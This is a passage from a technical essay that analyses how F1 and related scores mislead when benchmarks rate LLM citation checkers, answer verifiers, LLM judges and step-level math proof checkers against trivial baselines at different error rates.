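| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.4% | 10.4% | 23.0% | 0.19 |
| DOI lookup | 4.9% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 9.7% | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.3% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 0.05 |
| Flag everything | 1.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% | 0.04 |

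Of the thirteen tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro moves from twelfth by F1 on the benchmark to first at a 2% error rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2 drops from ninth to last.

Kim and colleagues put a large conference at about 10,000 submissions with 50 references each, or half a million references. If 2% were faulty, Gemini would flag about 29,000 references, of which 4,760 would be faulty. DeepSeek would flag about 353,000, of which 9,110 would be faulty. DeepSeek would raise about 73 more false alarms than Gemini for each additional faulty reference it found. Kim and colleagues accept that a high-recall tool could still be the better choice if missing a fabrication would have very serious consequences and there are enough people to check the flags, but few conferences could check 353,000 references by hand.

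Ranking the tools by precision gives the same order at error rates of 1%, 2% and 5%. The tool with the higher ratio of recall to false positive rate has the higher precision at any error rate. Kim and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's ranking carries over to real use and only the absolute precision changes. This is true of rankings by precision but not of rankings by F1.

Precision also has a weakness, because it doesn't measure how many of the errors a checker finds. When 2% of entries are faulty, the DOI lookup has slightly higher precision than Gemini 2.5 Flash (9.4% against 9.3%), although Flash finds more than twice as many faulty entries.

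At low error rates, the ranking is also sensitive to small changes in the false positive rate. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026 and again in September with the same prompt and settings. Recall rose from 0.752 to 0.906 and the false positive rate rose from 0.072 to 0.154, which they attribute to changes in the service behind the model's name. F1 on the benchmark rose from 0.830 to 0.890, but at a 2% error rate it would have fallen from 0.28 to 0.19, and the May version would have beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro.

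### How many citations are really faulty

The 2% figure is a rough guess, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because audits usually count affected papers instead of faulty references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a review of such audits and of the available tools, reports a fabricated reference in one of every 458 papers in 2025 and one of every 277 in early 2026. If a typical paper has 50 references and each affected paper has one fabrication, the later figure means about one reference in 14,000 is fabricated. Only about one in 1,500 of Gemini's flags would then be correct. HALLMARK also counts real papers cited with wrong details as faulty, and these are probably much more common than fabrications, so the relevant error rate for its tools could be much higher.

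Low precision is a problem for audits too. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, checked 464 candidate references by hand and confirmed 30 (6.5%) as fabricated. It counted only clear cases, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

If nearly all references are genuine, the share that a tool flags mostly reflects its false positive rate. At 2% errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro would flag 5.9% of references and DeepSeek-V3.2 would flag 70.6%, so neither figure is a good estimate of how many are faulty. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) describes an audit that went wrong in this way. Its first version reported that 17.0% of citations in AI survey papers could not be resolved. The revised version withdrew that figure because mistakes in reading references from PDF files had produced the same signs as fabrication.

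### When better tools get lower scores

Because F1 depends on the error rate, Kim and colleagues compare it only within a split. In their second public split, 519 of 831 entries (62.5%) are faulty, so flagging everything scores 0.769, up from 0.703 on the first. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the same recall on both splits and slightly more false alarms on the second, but its F1 rose from 0.727 to 0.776. Llama 4 Maverick's F1 also rose, from 0.707 to 0.729, but it went from just above the score for flagging everything to clearly below it.

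The distortion is larger on a third set, which tests papers published in 2024 and 2025, many of them after the models' training data ends. This set has 148 faulty entries and 300 genuine ones, so the error rate is 33% and flagging everything scores an F1 of 0.497. Kim and colleagues report that F1 fell to about 0.55 for models with earlier training cutoffs, and they attribute this to a rise in false alarms. To separate the effect of false alarms from that of the error rate, the fourth column of the table gives the calculated F1 at 33% errors if recall and the false positive rate had stayed the same.

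| Model | Recall, older → newer papers | False positive rate, older → newer | F1 at 33% errors with the older rates | F1, older → newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 → 0.958 | 0.411 → 0.759 | 0.63 | 0.766 → 0.546 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 → 0.980 | 0.702 → 0.759 | 0.55 | 0.727 → 0.558 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.500 → 0.844 | 0.100 → 0.595 | 0.59 | 0.631 → 0.555 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 → 0.626 | 0.050 → 0.250 | 0.60 | 0.627 → 0.588 |
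| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (May) | 0.781 → 0.818 | 0.127 → 0.120 | 0.77 | 0.827 → 0.793 |

GPT-5.1 lost 22 points of F1, 14 from the lower error rate and eight from worse behavior. If we change the model's behavior before the error rate in the calculation, behavior accounts for just three points. DeepSeek-V3.2's entire drop comes from the error rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught more faulty entries than before and raised slightly fewer false alarms, but its F1 still fell by three points.

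Kim and colleagues may still be right about the models. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of genuine recent papers, up from 41%, apparently because it treated unfamiliar papers as fabricated. But F1 is a poor measure of this problem. If the error rate had stayed at 54% in the newer set, Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 would have risen from 0.63 to 0.72, even though its false positive rate rose from 10% to 60%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also overtook DeepSeek-V3.2 on the newer papers, with an F1 of 0.588 against 0.558, even though its false positive rate was five times as high as before and DeepSeek's had barely changed. Gemini moved ahead because the error rate was 33%, below the 40% at which the two would tie with their original true and false positive rates.

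### Improvements that depend on the error rate

Comparing F1 only within a split avoids these false trends, but the ranking, and any decision a developer bases on it, still applies only at that split's error rate. Kim and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.6 consult bibtex-updater while it checked each entry. Recall rose from 0.781 to 0.990, but the false positive rate more than tripled, from 0.127 to 0.431. F1 on the first split rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.841. By the tie formula, the version with the tool has a higher F1 only if more than about half of the entries are faulty. At 2% errors, its F1 would be 0.09, compared with 0.20 without the tool.

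Kim and colleagues blame the models' tendency to flag an entry as soon as one database has no record of it, although every database lacks many real papers. They tested this with a simple program that searched three databases for each title. Flagging an entry if at least one database lacked it gave a false positive rate of 0.729, while flagging it only if all three lacked it gave 0.049. The second rule caught only 25% of the faulty entries, compared with 84% for the first, because many faulty entries describe real papers with a wrong author or venue.

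Prompt wording can have a similar effect. On a sample of 150 entries, GPT-5.1 had an F1 of 0.759 with the standard prompt and 0.755 with a shorter one. But the shorter prompt lowered the false positive rate from 0.580 to 0.212 and recall from 0.914 to 0.720. The F1 scores were so close because 54% of the entries were faulty, almost exactly the error rate at which the two prompts tie. If 2% were faulty, the shorter prompt's F1 would be about twice the standard prompt's.

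### Small models and weighted errors

Kim and colleagues also tested four small open-weight Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, to see whether a cheap local model could check citations. All four flagged more than 95% of the first split. Their F1 scores were between 0.702 and 0.704, almost the same as the score for flagging everything and well above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.627. The largest model did no better than the smallest. The median confidence they stated was 0.95, so their answers didn't reveal the problem either. At a 2% error rate, their precision would be about 2%, so a reviewer would learn almost nothing from a flag.

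HALLMARK's tier-weighted F1 rewards over-flagging even more. It counts each faulty entry once, twice or three times, depending on how much work a person would need to check it, but counts every false alarm once. The first split has 513 genuine entries and 606 faulty ones. The weights of the faulty entries add up to 1,243, as if 71% of all entries were faulty. Flagging everything would score 0.83, higher than all thirteen tools except the two Claude models. Kim and colleagues warn that over-flagging can inflate this score and report MCC alongside it.

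### What counts as faulty, and what counts as an answer

The error rate also depends on the definition of a faulty citation. In four of HALLMARK's fourteen types of faulty citation, the cited work is real but details such as the venue or the author list are wrong. Under the instructions for area chairs at the ICML 2026 conference, a reference counts as hallucinated only if no document with a similar title exists, which excludes most of these cases.

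On the second split, treating all four types as genuine would lower the share of faulty entries from 62.5% to 45.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 86% of the entries of these types and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 25%, so DeepSeek would have many more new false alarms. Its F1 would fall from 0.776 to about 0.65, while Gemini's would rise from 0.613 to about 0.64. DeepSeek's lead would shrink from 16 points to one or two, even though neither model's answers would change.

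Tools may also answer "uncertain", and Kim and colleagues leave those entries out when they score the language models. This usually changes the error rate very little. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "uncertain" on about 3% of the first split, and the published rates imply that 53.8% of the remaining entries were faulty, compared with 54.2% overall. How these answers are scored can matter much more. Bibtex-updater answered "uncertain" on 14% of entries, and its F1 is 0.880 if those entries count as passed, 0.937 if flagged and 0.971 if left out.

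In one case, missing answers made F1 impossible to calculate. DeepSeek-R1's run on the newer papers failed on 151 entries because of technical errors, which the software recorded as "uncertain". Those 151 included all 148 faulty entries. This left an error rate of zero among the rest, so Kim and colleagues reported only the false positive rate, 0.856.

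## Verifiers tested on strong and weak solvers, and the choice of which label counts

ReaLMistake, FinVerBench and HALLMARK treat "wrong" as the positive class. Many studies of verifiers treat "correct" as the positive class instead, because the verifier is meant to pick out good answers from a solver, the model that writes them. F1 is then misleadingly high on tests with few errors rather than tests with many.

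### Accepting everything

Let a be the solver's accuracy, so that a = 1 − p. A verifier that accepts every answer accepts all the right ones, so its recall on the "correct" label is 1. A share a of the answers it accepts are right, so its precision is a and

F1 = 2a / (1 + a).

This is the formula for flagging everything, with the solver's accuracy in place of the error rate. The score is close to 1 when the solver is strong. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), three large open-weight models reached 96.9% accuracy on grade-school math problems by majority vote over four attempts. Accepting all of those answers would give an F1 of 0.98.

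The same verdicts on the same data can score above or below a trivial baseline, depending on which label F1 is computed for. The careful detector has a recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.05, so when 80 of 100 answers are wrong, it accepts 19 of the 20 right answers and 32 of the wrong ones. Its F1 on the "correct" label is 38/(38 + 32 + 1), or 0.54, compared with 0.33 for accepting every answer. On the "wrong" label its F1 is 0.74, compared with 0.89 for flagging every answer.

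| Wrong answers | Careful, scored on "wrong" | Flag everything | Careful, scored on "correct" | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The condition for beating a detector that accepts everything also mirrors the earlier one. The share of right answers accepted, 1 − f, has to exceed a + (1 − a)(1 − r), which simplifies to f < pr. The careful detector meets this condition when more than about 8% of answers are wrong, and it beats flagging everything when fewer than 58% are. Between those two error rates, it beats the trivial detector whichever label is treated as positive.

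The meaning of terms like "false positive" also depends on which label counts as positive. *When Verification Fails* (2026) usually uses "false positive" for a right solution that the verifier rejects. Studies that score the "correct" label use it for a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, so their false positive rate is 1 − r in the notation used so far.

*When Verification Fails* also counts a rejection as a true positive only if the verifier identifies the actual error. In one test on 198 graduate-level science questions, the published counts imply that the verifier rejected 75 of 129 wrong solutions, but only 19 for a valid reason. Its F1 was 0.22. Counting all 75 rejections as true positives would raise it to 0.65, still below the 0.79 from rejecting every solution. Under the stricter rule, a verifier that rejects every solution without identifying any errors scores 0.

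### The 37-model study

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The nine datasets included Sudoku grids, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, competition mathematics and questions about science and common sense. All 37 models attempted the problems, and 21 of them, all trained further after pretraining, were the main verifiers.

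Lu and colleagues score the "correct" label and write precision in terms of the solver's accuracy. In the notation used here, their formula is

precision = a(1 − f) / (a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − r)).

They report accuracy, F1 and error rates, but the measure they recommend is "verifier gain", which is precision minus the solver's accuracy. Imagine a user who keeps sampling answers from the solver until the verifier accepts one. With enough attempts, the chance that the accepted answer is right equals the verifier's precision, whereas without a verifier it would be a. Accepting everything gives a precision of a, so its gain is 0. Subtracting a from the formula above gives

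gain = a(1 − a)(r − f) / (share of answers accepted).

The gain is therefore positive whenever a verifier rejects wrong answers more often than right ones, but it doesn't account for how many samples a user needs to get an accepted answer. At 80% errors, the careful detector has a gain of 0.17 and needs about two samples per accepted answer. The over-flagging detector from the earlier example passes only ten of 100 answers, and six of those are right, so its gain is 0.40, but it needs about ten samples per accepted answer. The gain also can't exceed 1 − a, so even a perfect verifier adds little to a strong solver.

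To test whether the measure predicts real improvements, Lu and colleagues ran this sampling procedure on 144 pairs of solvers and verifiers. The predicted gain matched the measured gain more closely when they allowed ten attempts per problem rather than three.

### Judging itself, its family and other families

The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers. For the strongest model families, it was largest when a model checked answers from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems did not gain more from checking themselves. They accepted more of the wrong answers written by themselves or other models in their family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Among 12 models compared in pairs, a verifier was also more likely to accept a wrong answer if its own solutions resembled the solver's.

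One possible reason for the small gains is that reasoning models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. This is suggestive, but the search also counted words like "wait", and it doesn't show whether the checks caught any mistakes.

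F1 rose with the verifier's own problem-solving accuracy in all three settings, and most steeply when models checked themselves, where the gain was smallest. Accepting every answer would produce the same pattern, though Lu and colleagues attribute the different slopes to changes in how many wrong answers the verifiers accepted. When a model checks itself, the better it solves problems, the more right answers it has to accept. If its accuracy rises from 30% to 80%, the F1 of accepting everything rises from 0.46 to 0.89. When models check other families, they all judge much the same solvers, so this baseline hardly changes.

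Plain accuracy has a similar problem, since a verifier that accepts everything has an accuracy of a. Partly because verifier accuracy rises with solver accuracy across tasks, Lu and colleagues conclude that tasks that are easy to solve tend to be easy to verify. But a verifier that accepted everything would show the same correlation. Their comparison of gains is better evidence that tasks differ, since gains were higher on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on tasks that mostly require factual knowledge. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, but checking a fact requires knowing it.

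### One verifier, fifteen solvers

Recalculating F1 for a different error rate, as in the 2% figures for citation checkers, assumes that r and f stay the same. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens to these rates when the solver changes, using 15 models as both solvers and verifiers on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language.

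Verifiers rejected a much smaller share of wrong answers when the solvers were stronger. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers used only problems on which every solver had given at least one wrong answer, so harder problems can't explain the difference. Verifiers also accepted a slightly larger share of right answers from stronger solvers.

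A drop that large matters far more than the error rate. Suppose a weak solver gets 50% of answers right and a strong one gets 90%. Suppose also that a verifier has the two rejection rates above and wrongly rejects 5% of each solver's right answers.

| | Weak solver | Strong solver, if r stayed at 0.68 | Strong solver, with r = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on "wrong" | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| F1 on "correct" | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
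| Accept everything, on "correct" | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Correcting only for the error rate predicts an F1 of 0.64 on the "wrong" label, three times the real figure. On the "correct" label, F1 rises from 0.84 on the weak solver to 0.93 on the strong one, even though the share of errors the verifier catches falls by three quarters. Accepting every answer from the strong solver would give a higher F1 on this label than using the verifier.

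Problem difficulty mainly affects the other rate, f. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers accepted more of the right answers as problems became easier. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, reports from their data that verification rejected 49.0% of right answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. Two test sets with the same error rate can therefore give very different F1 scores if one has harder problems.

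### Why the rates move

Stronger solvers make subtler mistakes. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to look for surface errors in wrong solutions, such as contradictions, bad arithmetic or a missing final answer, and found fewer in those from stronger solvers. A strong solver might overlook one case early and then reason consistently from there, which leaves few visible errors for a verifier to notice.

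On hard problems, verifiers often work out their own solution and compare it with the solver's. If its own solution is wrong, the verifier rejects a correct answer. This happened in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems. Two reasoning models that Zhou and colleagues tested as verifiers showed the same trends, though they also got better at catching errors as problems got easier.

In ReaLMistake, GPT-4-0125 caught far more of Llama 2's math errors than of GPT-4's, which hints at the first effect. But a judge's familiarity with the kind of answer can matter as well as the subtlety of the errors. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the right answer from a pair in which exactly one was right, so the error rate was always 50%. Judges trained on weak solvers' answers were less accurate on strong solvers' answers in every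 setting. But on the mathematics dataset, all but one of the judges trained on strong solvers' answers were less accurate on weak solvers' answers, although the drops were generally smaller. If subtlety were the only cause, the weak solvers' errors should have been easier for both groups of judges.

A verifier can also miss the same errors that the solver makes. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six models answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. To check whether the models were just lenient in general, the researchers also had each one judge wrong answers from all six, without saying who had written them. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own, after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing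 each solver's errors were.

The blind spot persisted when the model solved the problem again without seeing the proposed answer. In 79.0% of cases, its new answer matched or was compatible with the original error. A model's recall is therefore likely to be higher on other models' errors than on its own.

### Two solvers with nearly the same accuracy

The rates can differ even when the error rates are almost equal. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the model Mistral Large judge two solvers' answers to multiple-choice biology questions. The F1 scores in this table are calculated from the published rates.

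| Solver | Accuracy | r | f | F1 on "wrong" | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.766 | 0.348 | 0.254 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.718 | 0.395 | 0.012 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The judge has a lower F1 than flagging everything on one solver's answers and a higher F1 on the other's. If Gemma 3 had made as many errors as Qwen 2.5, the judge's F1 on its answers would still have been only 0.35. False alarms account for roughly three quarters of the gap between the judge's two F1 scores, since it rejected about a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers and about 1% of Qwen 2.5's. The rest comes from Gemma 3's lower error rate and from the judge catching a slightly smaller share of its errors.

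It isn't clear why. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also rejected 25.4% of Gemma 3's right answers, so the cause may lie in how Gemma 3 writes. Fiedler removed the final answer and asked the judges whether the remaining reasoning led to the correct answer, which could penalize a solver that writes brief explanations.

The difference also matters to anyone who uses a judge to estimate how accurate a solver is. The share of answers that a judge accepts is a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − r), so a researcher who knows r and f can solve for a:

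a = (share accepted − (1 − r)) / (r − f).

Mistral Large accepted 69.9% of Gemma 3's answers. With the rates measured on Qwen 2.5, the formula estimates Gemma 3's accuracy as (0.699 − 0.605)/0.383, or about 0.25, when it was actually 0.77. The corrected comparison therefore put Gemma 3 behind Qwen 2.5 by 33 points, when it was actually about 5 points ahead. The uncorrected comparison also wrongly put Gemma 3 behind, but by only 13 points.

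The formula works well if only the error rate changes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied the share of right answers in the set used to measure a judge's rates, and the average bias of the corrected estimates stayed below 0.007. But a new solver usually changes both the number and the kind of errors. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring a judge's rates separately for each solver, which requires more human labels.

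Researchers don't always have those labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same formula to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. The study measured GPT-5.4's error rates on a sample built around AI reviews and assumed that they also apply to pairs of human reviews, an assumption it calls "plausible but untested".

A solver changes as it learns, so a verifier used in training may catch most of the solver's errors at the start but miss many more by the end. *Checking the Checkers* points out that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of answers, so they may not show this change.

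## Step-checking benchmarks in mathematics: three different scores called F1

Several mathematics benchmarks test detectors on checking a solution step by step, because a verdict on the whole answer doesn't show where the mistake is. Most report a score called F1 or built from F1, but they calculate it in three different ways. For one detector, the same verdicts on the same proofs give 0.88 by one method and 0.30 by another.

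### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench set the usual format in December 2024. The detector reads a problem and a solution split into numbered steps, then outputs the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. For the cosine problem described earlier, the correct output is 2, because the false rule appears in the third step and numbering starts at 0. A detector that flags this solution but names a different step gets no credit.

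Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error because the steps after an error are hard to judge. If a solution finds x = 2 when x is really 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but uses the wrong number. Even the first error is hard to locate. Among the Omni-MATH solutions that stayed in the benchmark, the first three experts agreed on 80% of the correct ones but only 48% of the faulty ones. Across the whole benchmark, Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions because too few experts agreed.

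Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *AdvancedMathBench* that the first error is often trivial and a later one ruins the proof. Their experts read each proof to the end and separate fatal errors from those that a small correction would fix.

### How ProcessBench calculates F1

Zheng and colleagues calculate two accuracies. One is the share of faulty solutions for which the detector names the right step (e), and the other is the share of correct solutions that it passes (c). Their F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

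F1 = 2ec / (e + c).

Precision doesn't appear in this formula. A detector that flags every solution passes no correct ones, so c is 0 and the score is 0 at any error rate. The next table compares this score with the ordinary F1 of flagging everything, calculated from the published counts. Ordinary F1 counts flagging a faulty solution as a success even if the detector names the wrong step.

| Part of ProcessBench | Faulty solutions | Flag everything, ordinary F1 | Flag everything, ProcessBench F1 | o1-mini, ProcessBench F1 |
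|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 of 400 (52%) | 0.68 | 0 | 0.93 |
| MATH | 594 of 1,000 (59%) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.89 |
| OlympiadBench | 661 of 1,000 (66%) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Omni-MATH | 759 of 1,000 (76%) | 0.86 | 0 | 0.82 |

The problems get harder from top to bottom. As they do, the score of OpenAI's o1-mini, the best of the 25 models tested, falls, while the ordinary F1 of flagging everything rises. On Omni-MATH, o1-mini's 0.82 isn't directly comparable with the 0.86 from flagging everything, because the two scores measure different things. The model passed 92% of the correct solutions and named the exact first error in 75% of the faulty ones. Its ordinary F1 would be at least 0.84, and probably much higher, because ordinary F1 also counts faulty solutions that it flagged at the wrong step as correct detections.

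Llama 3.1 8B came close to flagging everything. It passed only 2 of the 241 correct Omni-MATH solutions, so it scored 0.016 even though it located 32% of the errors. If it flagged nearly all the faulty solutions too, its ordinary F1 would be about 0.86. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored almost the same, 0.018, because it passed 98% of the correct solutions but located under 1% of the errors. A low score therefore doesn't show whether a detector flags too many solutions or too few, but Zheng and colleagues also publish the separate accuracies on correct and faulty solutions, which show the difference.

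### What guessing can score

Some detectors that ignore the solution can score above 0. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) estimates how often a rule based only on a step's position would find the first error. The highest rate it reports for faulty Omni-MATH solutions is 22.5%.

Suppose a detector flags a share q of solutions at random and uses such a rule to pick the step. If the rule is right with probability g, then e = gq and c = 1 − q. The score is highest when q = 1/(1 + √g), where it equals 2g/(1 + √g)². For g = 0.225, the detector does best by flagging 68% of solutions, which gives a score of about 0.21.

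Nine of the 25 models scored lower than this on Omni-MATH, including three of the six process reward models, which are trained to score individual steps. But a low score doesn't prove that a model was guessing. Llama 3 70B scored 0.20 because it rarely flagged anything, passing 92% of the correct solutions. It still located 11% of the errors, whereas a random detector that passed as many correct solutions would locate under 2%.

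### Hard2Verify gives the score a new name

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, collected 200 proofs that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labeling all 1,860 steps. The benchmark uses ProcessBench's score but calls it "balanced F1", according to a footnote, to avoid confusion with ordinary F1. Some later papers still use the name F1. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports the ProcessBench score as F1, and *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) specifies that its F1 always refers to locating the exact first error.

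Hard2Verify has three tasks: labeling every step, judging whole proofs and finding the first error. The error rate depends on the task. Wrong steps make up 42% of the total (780 steps), partly because any step that relies on an earlier mistake counts as wrong. A proof is faulty if even one step is wrong, and the published rates imply that 158 of the 200 proofs (79%) are faulty. A detector that flags everything would get an ordinary F1 of 0.59 on the steps and 0.88 on the proofs.

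A detector's own rates also change when whole proofs are scored instead of single steps. GPT-5 flagged 79% of wrong steps and 6% of right ones. A proof counts as flagged if any of its steps is flagged, and by that rule GPT-5 flagged 94% of faulty proofs and 14% of correct ones.

| Detector | Balanced F1, steps | Balanced F1, whole proofs | Balanced F1, first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
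| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

The weaker language models accepted nearly everything as correct. On the first-error task, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 41 of the 42 correct proofs but located only 2 of the 158 errors. The average of those two rates is 0.49, but their harmonic mean is 0.025.

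The same model had averaged 0.58 on ProcessBench. The two scores are comparable because both use the same formula, and balanced F1 doesn't depend on the error rate if a detector's two accuracies stay the same. The drop therefore reflects worse performance on harder material.

A score of 0.50 is too high a baseline for random guessing at finding the first error, because a detector would need to name the right step in about half of the faulty proofs to reach it. If picking a step by its position worked 20% of the time, as it roughly does on ProcessBench, the best possible guesser would score about 0.19. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best of the process reward models, scored 0.37. Pandit and colleagues are therefore too harsh when they treat 0.50 as the score for random guessing and conclude that even the best of these models are well below it.

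### Averaging two F1 scores

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MPBench*, calculate ordinary F1 twice, once with "wrong" as the positive class and once with "correct", and average the two. Flagging everything scores 2p/(1 + p) on the first and 0 on the second, so the average is

p / (1 + p).

If the F1 scores for wrong and correct items are averaged, a detector that flags everything scores 0.33 when half the items are wrong and 0.44 when 80% are. This is half its inflated F1 for wrong items. The F1-multiplied score from machine translation, which multiplies the two F1 scores, would give it 0.

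Xu and colleagues present their score as an extension of ProcessBench's, which they incorrectly describe as F1 on the "wrong" label. Only 322 of MPBench's 3,703 step-checking items are mathematics.

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) had already introduced a weighted average of the two F1 scores for mathematics, and also cites ProcessBench as the model for it. Its solutions average 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 (16%) are wrong. In the table below, the last column and the scores for the two trivial detectors are calculated.

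| Model | Right steps passed | Wrong steps flagged | Average of two F1 scores | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 89.0% | 49.8% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 95.0% | 13.0% | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Pass everything | 100% | 0% | 0.46 | 0 |
| Flag everything | 0% | 100% | 0.14 | 0 |

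RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B misses 87% of the wrong steps, but its average is 0.54 because F1 on the "correct" label is high for almost any detector that passes most steps. The two scores also rank Gemini and GPT-4o in opposite order. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), which uses both benchmarks, says PRMBench's score differs "slightly" from ProcessBench's, but for RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B the two formulas give results 31 points apart.

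The score for random guessing also depends on the error rate. Song and colleagues list it as 0.50, which holds if half the steps are wrong. At PRMBench's error rate, flagging half the steps at random would score about 0.43, less than accepting every step as correct.

However, the average penalizes false alarms. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), which applies it to medical reasoning, a reward model that caught 83.8% of wrong steps scored only 0.56 because it also flagged many right ones, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.75.

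### One set of verdicts, three scores

The next table gives all three F1 scores for the whole-proof verdicts on Hard2Verify. The real detectors' balanced F1 scores are published, and the rest are calculated from the two rates and the 79% error rate.

| Detector | Faulty proofs flagged | Correct proofs flagged | Ordinary F1 on "wrong" | Average of two F1 scores | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
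| GPT-5 | 93.7% | 14.3% | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 79.7% | 11.9% | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.9% | 2.4% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.5% | 2.4% | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 95.9% | 82.4% | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0 |

Skywork-PRM-7B, a process reward model, has a slightly higher ordinary F1 than gpt-oss-120B, but its balanced F1 is 54 points lower. It flags about half of all correct steps, so it leaves few correct proofs unflagged. Its first-error score is even lower, at 0.08, because it identified the first wrong step in only 5.5% of faulty proofs. Depending on the formula and the task, its "F1" for finding faulty proofs could be 0.88, 0.57, 0.30 or 0.08. Judging by the percentages, its rates come from fewer than the full 200 proofs, so they are less certain than those of the language models.

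Ordinary F1 and balanced F1 are nearly equal for Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Both models raise so few false alarms that their precision and specificity are close to 1, and using one instead of the other in the formula barely changes the score. The scores differ most for detectors that flag too much.

If Hard2Verify had used ordinary F1 for whole proofs, only two of the 23 language models it tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have scored higher than a detector that flags every proof as wrong. GPT-5 mini would have scored less than 0.001 below that detector. All 23 models score higher than the detector on balanced F1.

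### Other ways to report the same results

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports precision and recall on Hard2Verify instead of balanced F1. In its method, a language model rewrites a proof as short, self-contained modules and checks each one separately. The method is run up to eight times and a step is flagged if any run flags it, so recall rises and precision tends to fall with each added run.

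With GPT-5.4 mini, the method found around 90% of the wrong steps, about as many as direct prompting, and with eight runs it raised 28% fewer false flags per proof. For whole proofs, it had much better recall than direct prompting but not consistently better precision. Flagging everything would give a precision of 0.42 on steps and 0.79 on proofs, so a precision of 0.80 would be impressive for steps but barely better than flagging everything for proofs.

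As with ReaLMistake, a reader can calculate the false positive rate from precision, recall and the error rate, and then any of the three scores. An ordinary F1 alone isn't enough, because a value of about 0.88 on these proofs could come from a detector like gpt-oss-120B or one like Skywork-PRM-7B.

Another option is to fix the false positive rate and report recall. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) does this for a reviewer who can tolerate rejecting at most 5% of valid proofs. At that limit on Hard2Verify, its method caught 84.7% of invalid proofs, compared with 69.2% for voting among repeated verdicts, and so left half as many invalid proofs for people to check.

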